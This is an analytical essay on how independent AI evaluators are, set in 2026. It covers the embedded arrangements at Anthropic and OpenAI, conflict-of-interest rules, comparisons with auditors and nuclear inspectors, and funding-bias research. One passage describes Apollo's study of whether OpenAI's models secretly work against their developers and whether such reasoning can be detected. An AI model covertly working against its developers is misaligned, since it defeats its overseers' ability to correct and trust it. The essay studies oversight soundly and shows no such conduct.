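The prospect of being bought can also create a conflict of interest. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it would be more valuable independent. If this is true, its managers' willingness to turn down that much money is a good sign. But investors in other evaluators will have noticed the price, and the most likely buyers of evaluators are the companies whose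 models they examine.

Nonprofits have no shares to sell, but they can face a similar problem if companies pay them for their work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC an auditor's worry about an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" METR avoids this problem by taking no fees, but few evaluators could do the same because few can raise $71 million.

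### The promises of September 2026

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Testing only then can miss dangerous behaviour that appears during training or when the company uses the model internally. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer, with access similar to an employee's.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to embed evaluators in Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman agreed at once and promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The idea had a precedent at Anthropic, which had recently said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned to have METR independently review the company's incidents.

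A few days later, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said it would pay for Accenture's work directly because the work was urgent, although it thought the money should eventually come from governments or a pool of contributors.

Accenture already had another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced a partnership with Accenture to help businesses adopt Claude and to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). A damaging report by Faculty could therefore hurt sales elsewhere in Accenture. When NPR asked about this, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention the problem.

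On 29 September, the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator but does not specify what the evaluator may see or publish.

The companies and evaluators had to negotiate those terms themselves. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's promise, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

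Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Redaction and approval can be hard to separate in practice, because an evaluator may need to describe how a company trained a model to explain why the model is dangerous, and the company may regard that description as a trade secret.

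### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI then dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

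Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. OpenAI rejected this description, saying it was still committed to embedding outside assessors and was completing contracts with them.

The two accounts are compatible, because an employee could break a rule on confidential information by telling an evaluator something useful. Outsiders would have to see the messages to judge whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished people for being too open. Either way, the dismissals probably made other employees more careful, which matters because evaluators often don't know which records to ask for until someone inside the company mentions them.

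More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking companies to protect people from retaliation. The letter also called for broad access and for evaluators to control their own findings.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 14 October METR proposed that AI companies let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly and disclose what they could not see or publish. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

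The six evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic excluded the design because evaluators may also work with its rivals, but said it could share it when the stakes justified it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing.

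Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove passages that fall into narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction is unjustified, as long as it does not reveal the passage. This safeguard would at least let readers know that something was missing, but they would have to take METR's word against Anthropic's about whether it mattered.

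Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

1. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
3. At the top level, where METR is so far alone, evaluators have employee-like access and similar rights to publish.

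SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Starting cautiously with an unfamiliar partner is sensible, but it gives SecureBio a clear incentive to soften any criticism it may need to make, because it has to impress Anthropic with the same review.

Anthropic says that embedded evaluators should own none of its shares and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition, since it takes no fees and planned to use its own money for the work. Faculty, which Anthropic pays, does not seem to meet it. Embedded evaluators work in a company's offices, on its computers and with its permission, so they cannot be fully independent of its operations.

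Anthropic defended the idea by comparing its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, though it admitted that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements, each for a particular task, with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave.

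Apollo has the most clearly defined arrangement. A team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers. They will check four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that the models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

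OpenAI and Apollo agree in advance on the models, periods and questions that the team may examine. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, trade secrecy or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain how the removal weakens its conclusions.

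The rules for interviews are stricter. Apollo's researchers can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must tell OpenAI before having a serious conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

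A rule against printing unconfirmed remarks protects readers from office gossip. But the rule and the need for OpenAI's approval together make it hard for a worried employee to warn an evaluator privately. The recent dismissals give employees another reason not to try.

METR has more freedom within a smaller area. It will look for harmful behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and can choose what to investigate within that run. A second METR study, of the systems OpenAI uses to spot bad behaviour, was still under discussion. Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough, and plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results when deciding whether to release a model.

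Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and correct training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the help, but a firm that helps fix a model during training is badly placed to judge afterwards whether the model is safe.

The table sets out the main terms at both companies.

| Evaluator | Who pays | What it may see | Who controls publication |
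|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Undecided in early October | Anthropic reserves approval over new evaluators' reports |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not reported | Material for one chapter of a risk report | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams see | METR, with narrow redactions by Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Not reported | Agreed models, records and staff | Apollo, after OpenAI's redactions |
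| METR at OpenAI | METR, under its general policy | Models and records from one large training run | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not reported | Safety tests carried out after training | Transluce, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | The inner workings of models in training | Goodfire, after OpenAI's redactions |

Critics said that OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back".

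Korbak had just lost his job there, but the published terms support what he said. An employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and could not read Slack would find it hard to do the job. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of the promise but is worth having, since nobody forced OpenAI to allow it. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a company can offer more.

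At either company, an evaluator can keep working only as long as the company is willing. Apollo's project ends after four months unless OpenAI agrees to another. Because the companies own the computers and control the accounts, they can presumably cut off access whenever they like, whatever a contract lets the evaluator claim afterwards. Evaluators can leave too, and a company that threw out METR would get bad publicity. Letting an agreement lapse and choosing a friendlier evaluator for the next one would attract much less attention. Kokotajlo therefore wants the law to require outside evaluations and to say how thorough they must be.

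## Rules meant to keep institutes independent

No American law specifies how independent an AI evaluator has to be, so evaluators and AI companies have written their own rules. Most of these rules are about money, though independence also depends on other things.

### Four kinds of independence

An institute has independence of income if it could carry on without money from the company it studies or from people tied to that company. It has independence of personal interest if the people who make its judgements have nothing to gain or lose from the result. It has independence of access if the company cannot withhold the models and records it needs, or cut off access partway through the work. It has independence of publication if it decides for itself what to publish.

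METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how an institute can have one kind of independence without another. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it what METR called "unprecedented access" to internal data for about 11 weeks, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also said Anthropic's August public risk report understated the acceleration. These findings were unwelcome for a company about to list on the stock market, and an evaluator controlled by Anthropic would be very unlikely to have published them.

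But Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. Although METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, Anthropic removed much of the evidence it had found most informative, according to a German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR could only say that this had happened and list the evidence it could discuss. It admitted that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

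Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). In the same statement, he said that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He thought the redacted details would help rivals speed up too, which is a respectable reason for leaving them out. Anthropic's later agreement with METR's embedded team allows only narrow redactions.

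Other institutes have different limitations. FLI's endowment gives it an independent income, but it has no right to examine unreleased models. Epoch AI controls most of what it publishes, but it owns AI stocks.

### What the rules say

Under its strictest rule, METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The ban therefore covers gifts that employees recommend through donor-advised funds, though METR might not recognize such a gift if it arrived anonymously. The rule METR described in March 2026 was narrower and did not cover every employee.

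METR promises to reduce its staff's conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Under its policy, which the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), staff should write down every detail of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test can cover situations that nobody thought to list. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess what the outsider would think.

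Apollo Research charges for its work, so its November 2025 norms limit how payment can influence it. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, separate grants or investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and work that would misrepresent its research. Anyone Apollo considers to have a financial interest in an organization must stay out of that evaluation. This rule is stricter than METR's promise, which allows a researcher with a conflict of interest to take part if METR discloses the conflict. But unlike FAR.AI's policy, Apollo's norms don't limit how much of its income can come from AI companies.

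Anthropic's rule is that embedded evaluators should own none of its shares and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic decides who qualifies, and it chose Faculty despite paying for Faculty's work.

The nearest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the think tank RAND among the other founding members, and says the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) names the standard's authors in its references, and they include staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules by which others are supposed to judge them.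 This is common in young professions. American accountants, for example, set their own auditing standards for decades.

AEF-1 requires that the company have no organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers particular conflicts, such as whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes these clauses and argues that they are full of loopholes.

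The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in its September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Under the letter's conditions, embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, and their funding should continue after an unflattering report. Companies should be able to redact findings only for a limited time and for a few reasons, such as security and customers' privacy. Faculty would probably fail the condition on other business because of Accenture's partnership with Anthropic. Nobody can enforce the letter, however, and it calls for someone to codify and enforce conditions like these.

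Some institutes have published no rule on gifts from AI company staff. In March 2026 Transformer named the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI as examples. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these institutes would accept such gifts. Such a rule can be short. The Tarbell Center, the small nonprofit that publishes Transformer, states in one sentence that it does not currently accept personal donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

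### Four hard cases

The table compares how the rules, going by their wording, would apply to situations that evaluators face.

| Case | METR | Apollo Research | Anthropic | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A donor owns shares in the company | Allows it unless the donor works at a frontier AI company | Allows it | Allows it, unless the gift counts as financial dependence | Allows it without requiring disclosure, according to Bak-Coleman |
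| An evaluator is discussing a job there | Requires disclosure if METR cannot remove the conflict | Requires recusal if the job counts as a financial interest | Does not mention it | Checklist misses it; general duty to disclose may cover it |
| An evaluator's spouse works there | Requires disclosure if METR cannot remove the conflict | Requires recusal if the spouse's pay counts as a financial interest | Does not mention it | Checklist question on jobs misses it; general duty to disclose may cover it |
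| The evaluator fears losing the next assessment | Can disclose the fear but not remove it | Bans pay that depends on results, but cannot guarantee another contract | Anthropic controls access | Does not deal with it, according to Bak-Coleman |

None of the rules clearly covers donors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt founded with his wife, and METR has also received some of Tallinn's money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both men invested in Anthropic's first round. Neither works for a frontier AI company, so METR's ban does not apply to them, and its conflict test covers staff, not donors. METR's 2024 grant from the fund is too small to matter much beside its other income, but the ban would also allow a shareholder in a frontier AI company to supply a third of METR's income, which would matter more.

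METR could ask its largest donors to declare any stakes in companies it assesses. That would be harder with the pooled funds on its list of supporters, because they combine money from many people.

One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment published in November. The question on AEF-1's checklist covers only staff who work for the company during the evaluation, so METR truthfully answered no. But METR disclosed the talks in its assessment under its own policy, and Bak-Coleman found them there. Readers learned about the conflict, though disclosure doesn't prevent an evaluator who hopes to be hired from softening the wording.

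Medicine and other sciences have stricter rules on past and future jobs. Bak-Coleman points out that the journal PNAS asks its authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months. Under that rule, METR would have had to declare that Tom Cunningham, who worked on its Frontier Risk Report, had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies the report covered. Two American heart associations let experts with ties to an affected company or a competitor join discussions about treatment guidelines, but not vote on the recommendations.

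A version of that rule would suit evaluators, who may need a former employee's knowledge of how a company works. The former employee could explain the records while someone else wrote the conclusions.

METR's test deals best with a spouse who works for the company, because most people would trust an assessment less if the assessor's household income came from it. Apollo's recusal rule should lead to the same answer, since couples usually share money, but its wording leaves the decision to Apollo. AEF-1's employment question covers only the evaluation staff, so an evaluator might answer every question on the checklist honestly and still forget the broader general duty to disclose. The rules are even vaguer about siblings, close friends and former housemates.

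No form can remove an evaluator's fear of losing the next assessment. METR and Redwood admitted that a related worry had influenced how they wrote the Hugging Face report. In its letter, the Forum asks for secure funding, which would protect an evaluator's salaries but would not oblige a company to invite the evaluator back. A company could reduce the fear by promising an evaluator several years of access, regardless of its findings.

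Outsiders also have trouble checking whether anyone follows the rules. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1's criteria to twelve evaluation projects, but relied on outward signs of independence because the contract terms were secret.

### Criticism of METR and the Forum

When Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators at Anthropic, he named METR as an example. Critics immediately began examining METR's connections with the company. In the New York Post article *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's handpicked super-woke globalists*, Barrabi (2026) traced METR to leading figures in effective altruism and mocked its staff for their supposed views on borders and pronouns. Some of the ties are relevant to whether METR's tests are sound, but those views are not.

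The Post's main example was Paul Christiano, who founded the organization that METR grew out of. In *„Altruismul Eficient”, ideologia „Woke” și schemele șefilor AI*, a Romanian article based on the Post's, Arvinte (2026) says that Christiano used to be Amodei's housemate and colleague and was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Arvinte adds that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

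Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosure confirms the shared house and employer, and METR's website lists Cotra as technical staff. The claims about the trusteeship and the marriage come from the press reports. If those claims are correct, Cotra has a personal tie that METR should disclose whenever she assesses Anthropic.

Cotra does not seem to have gone easy on the company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes her as commenting on her colleagues' November assessment that she thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. One comment cannot show that a tie never matters, but it is the opposite of what the Post's readers would have expected.

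Arvinte quotes David Sacks telling people to stop pretending that Anthropic's motivation was purely altruistic. A year earlier, as the White House's AI czar, Sacks had accused Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", meaning shaping regulation for its own benefit (Fortune, 2025). His complaints were mainly about the company and its politics, and he did not point to an error in METR's work.

In a post that drew nearly five million views, the Substack writer Kevin Bass argued that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR, and that METR then gives Anthropic favourable reviews. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without verifying it.

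Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. This supports the first part of Bass's claim, although the latest tax filing for Good Ventures does not mention Anthropic by name. Alexander Berger answered that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. The link to METR is weaker. METR's public list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, so it doesn't rule out indirect support. METR's reviews were also not all favourable.

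SE Gyges argued in the newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not independent enough and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people in charge of a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges thought METR might have to withdraw too if the same standard applied. That may be too sweeping, because METR could keep staff with close ties off a particular assessment, though there may be few suitable researchers with no friends at Anthropic.

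METR is certainly small. Its six embedded evaluators can investigate a few important questions, but they cannot supervise a company with thousands of employees.

The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because METR can publish criticism but cannot delay a model or demand a document, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges also said that offering METR as a check was suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight. This goes too far, since a company trying to evade oversight would not have given METR the data for its November report.

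After its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic, METR said that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". Its priority was to develop methods that governments or other auditors could use. Gyges's criticism therefore applies more to Amodei, who compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, than to anything METR claimed in those years. METR has since taken on a larger role and now defends its independence by citing its refusal to take company money and its promise to disclose conflicts of interest, neither of which gives it power over Anthropic.

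Bak-Coleman then wrote about the whole Forum in two posts in late November and early December. In the first, he described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities start evaluators, and staff move between all of them. One of his examples was Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a Forum member, and had worked for OpenAI, CSET and the funder Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman took these details from Guidelight's website.

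Bak-Coleman asked how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". Most people would be suspicious. He is right that evaluators need the public's trust as well as good intentions, but the comparison leaves out donors such as Tallinn, who warned about AI long before he owned shares in Anthropic. Bak-Coleman allowed for exceptions among the Forum's members. He had used AI extensively to draw his chart of the connections, and he asked readers to report mistakes.

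People involved in the Forum responded by sending him AEF-1, and he wrote the second post about it. He complained that the standard runs to 19 pages yet ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest, while the policy of the main committee of medical journal editors fits on about a page. The standard's length matters less than its lack of specific questions about past jobs, job offers and family, which would add only a few lines.

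One of Bak-Coleman's examples, Goodfire, is less conclusive than it sounds. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not forbid the work. The open letter says frontier companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, but does not say whether a small stake counts as ownership.

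### Auditors, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Amodei and his critics both compare evaluators to inspectors in other industries. Bak-Coleman thinks the idea of embedding evaluators comes from nuclear safety, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. The table compares the American versions of these inspections and audits.

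| Inspector | Who appoints them | Who pays them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of a listed company | Independent directors of the company | The company | The same directors, but the company must announce it |
| Examiner at a large national bank | The regulator | The regulator, from fees charged to banks | The regulator |
| Resident inspector at a nuclear plant | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The Commission, mostly from fees charged to the industry | The Commission |
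| Embedded AI evaluator | The AI company | Donors in METR's case, Anthropic in Faculty's | The AI company |

Financial auditors are the most similar to AI evaluators, because the company they check pays them. This arrangement has sometimes gone badly, as when Arthur Andersen earned large consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing accounts that hid Enron's debts, and both firms collapsed.

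In 2002 Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish them. An audit firm also loses its independence if a member of the audit team takes a senior finance job at the client within a year. A listed company must have an auditor. If it replaces that auditor, it must tell investors about any serious disagreements between them, and the old auditor can say publicly whether the company's account is accurate.

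An AI company that let an evaluator's contract lapse would not have to tell anyone why. It could easily choose to follow the rule for auditors, by promising to announce each evaluator's departure and let the evaluator comment.

Bank examiners and resident nuclear inspectors have much stronger protection because they work for the government. A nuclear plant must give its resident inspectors free office space and the same access as regular employees. METR's team at Anthropic also has office space and access similar to some employees', but the nuclear inspectors have theirs by law. The plant's managers cannot remove an inspector for writing a harsh report, and the inspector's agency can order the plant to shut down.

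An inspector can also take money from an industry without becoming dependent on it. Banks and power companies pay fees to the public agencies that regulate them, and cannot stop paying because they dislike a report. METR takes no money from Anthropic but is more vulnerable to this kind of pressure, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments. No single company could then punish an evaluator by withholding payment. But the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, would start the fund, so the companies together might still influence who received the money. A pooled fund would also not secure evaluators' access to the companies' models.

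*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) recommends a European body, similar to the auditors' oversight board, that would approve AI evaluators, review them regularly and check their methods and results. The body's standards for evaluators' conduct would follow an earlier proposal modelled on the American board. The European AI Office has since held a workshop on the qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have, and published a report on the workshop, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

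## Whether funding changes what researchers study and conclude

Rules about donations and conflicts of interest are worth having only if such ties can change research. Medical researchers have tested for decades whether they do. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, most reports of drug trials name the sponsor, and trials of similar drugs are often alike enough to combine. Researchers can therefore group trials by funder and count how often the results in each group favoured the sponsor's product.

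### Drug trials and tobacco research

Lundh and colleagues' 2017 Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined findings from 75 papers, covering more than 8,000 trials, that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50% of the other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64% of the company-sponsored studies would be favourable on the first and 67% on the second.

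Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the margins of error run from 1.17 to 1.37 for results and from 1.19 to 1.51 for conclusions. But Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate-quality and the evidence on conclusions as low-quality. Only four papers compared findings about harm, too few to show whether sponsorship affected those findings.

The sponsored studies did better than the others on blinding, which means hiding who gets which treatment, and about as well on most other standard checks of rigor. However, their conclusions agreed less often with their own results.

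An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, also found no sign that industry-funded studies used poorer methods. It suggested that companies sometimes compare their drug with an unsuitable alternative, and that unwelcome results may go unpublished. A company that tests a new painkiller against too small a dose of an old one can run the trial carefully and still get the result it wants. Peer review offers little protection against this, because reviewers judge the study they are given and seldom consider studies that were not done.

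In more recent research, company involvement is still associated with favourable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those funded jointly by industry and others. Bias may not explain all of this gap, since a company is unlikely to pay for a whole trial unless earlier tests went well.

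Much of what institutes publish about AI policy resembles expert commentary more than a drug trial. *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors’ Positions on Harms of Varenicline* examined opinion pieces about a drug that helps people stop smoking. Among pieces with industry funding or authors with conflicts of interest, 67 were positive about the drug and 13 were not. Among the rest, 55 were positive and 86 were not. The odds of a positive view were about eight times as high in the first group. This doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, because a company would naturally hire doctors who already liked its drug.

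Researchers without company money can be biased too. In animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, independent researchers found larger benefits than industry-sponsored ones, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. Perhaps academics needed striking results to publish, while companies wanted to know early whether a drug would fail. Even so, 18 of the 19 sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 independent ones, though with so few studies the difference could be due to chance.

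Tobacco companies sometimes controlled research directly. The 16 Cities Study compared people's exposure to second-hand smoke at home and at work. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, write that the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds originated the study as part of the industry's plan to block a federal standard on second-hand smoke, and had substantial control of it throughout. The study combined workplaces that restricted smoking with those that did not, which made exposure at work look low.

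Barnes and colleagues analyzed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion, that smoke-free workplaces would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers and almost end it for most others. Glantz was not neutral either, since he opposed the industry and it had worked with politicians to block his funding. But readers could check his argument because the data were available.

The tobacco industry also influenced research by choosing what to pay for, which could work even if the scientists were completely honest. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts that tobacco companies set up a research council, which by 1986 had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the science was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals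 that accepted that smoking was dangerous and favoured ones that might blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

### How far the comparison applies to institutes

We cannot use the medical figures to estimate how much a grant from Coefficient Giving affects an institute, because drug and tobacco companies paid for research on their own products. Most institutes get their money from philanthropists, who may own shares in an AI company but do not run one. The closest match to a sponsored drug trial is a test that an AI company pays for, such as Epoch AI's FrontierMath.

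Any bias from funding could also go in either direction, whereas a drug company clearly hopes a trial will show that its drug works. As a philanthropist who fears AI, Tallinn may want evidence of danger, but as an investor he might prefer reassurance.

Research on existential risk leaves more room for bias than a drug trial does. Researchers running a trial can count how many patients recovered, but those estimating the risk of extinction over the next century have no repeated outcomes to count, so they have to rely more on judgement. A funder that picks researchers whose judgement it trusts therefore has more influence over what they conclude.

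### How selection works without pressure

A funder can change the balance of views among funded researchers without anyone changing their mind or hiding a finding. Suppose 100 researchers apply for grants. Half want to halt AI development, and half want to make AI safer by working with the companies. If the funder supports 20 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second, it funds 10 researchers who favour a halt and 30 who favour working with the companies. The applicants were evenly divided, but the funded researchers are split 25 to 75 per cent.

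The odds that a funded researcher favours working with the companies are 3 to 1. Among the 60 rejected applicants, 20 favour it and 40 do not, so the odds are 1 to 2. A comparison like the one in the varenicline study would therefore show the odds to be six times as high for people with grants. That is close to the eightfold difference in that study, even though money has influenced no one's opinion in this example.

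The imbalance can grow over time because funded researchers teach students and hire assistants, some of whom later apply for grants. The table shows what happens if each new set of 100 applicants has the same mix of views as the researchers funded before them, and the funder keeps the same approval rates.

| Round | Applicants for a halt | Applicants for working with companies | Funded, for a halt | Funded, for working with companies | Share of funded who favour a halt |
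|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 2 | 25 | 75 | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 2 | 54 | 4% |

The actual change would be slower, because real students copy their teachers less faithfully and some people enter the field because they disagree with it. Other funders can also correct it. If a second funder of the same size had the opposite preferences and supported different people, it would add 30 researchers who favour a halt and 10 who don't, making 40 of each. But a funder with a tenth of the money would add only three and one, raising the share who favour a halt from 25 to about 30 per cent. Coefficient Giving's size therefore matters even if its staff are fair-minded.

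The approval rates in the example don't reveal the funder's motives. The funder may dislike the idea of a halt, or it may think the first group's proposals were badly written or had no chance of success. Either way, the public would hear mostly from people who want to work with the companies.

### Studies of AI researchers and their funding

Abdalla and Abdalla searched the published CVs and websites of computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants and awards from 14 technology companies. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52 per cent) had received such money at some time. Among those who had published at least one paper on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58 per cent) had. When the researchers also counted past jobs and support during graduate study, the ethics figure rose to 32 of 33.

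These figures measure ties and do not show what anyone concluded. Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine the funding of another 118 academics, and they acknowledge that four elite universities may not be typical. Their broadest count treats an old internship the same as a large grant. Among all the AI researchers with known funding, 48 out of 83 (58 per cent) had received company money, the same share as among those who wrote about ethics. The companies therefore do not seem to have favoured people who wrote about ethics over other AI researchers, though they may have favoured the friendlier ones among them.

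Abdalla and Abdalla argue that academics who need grants will adjust their research questions to suit funders, and that repeated friendly contact changes people's views without their noticing. They do not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone. Both effects are plausible, but a list of who received money cannot show how often they happen.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how the AI safety community develops and spreads its ideas. They examine four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence* with it, and later builds language models at a technology company while following safety research on the community's forums. The student's friends, reading and career advice all come from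 the same circle, so the student is likely to absorb its views before any funder chooses between applicants.

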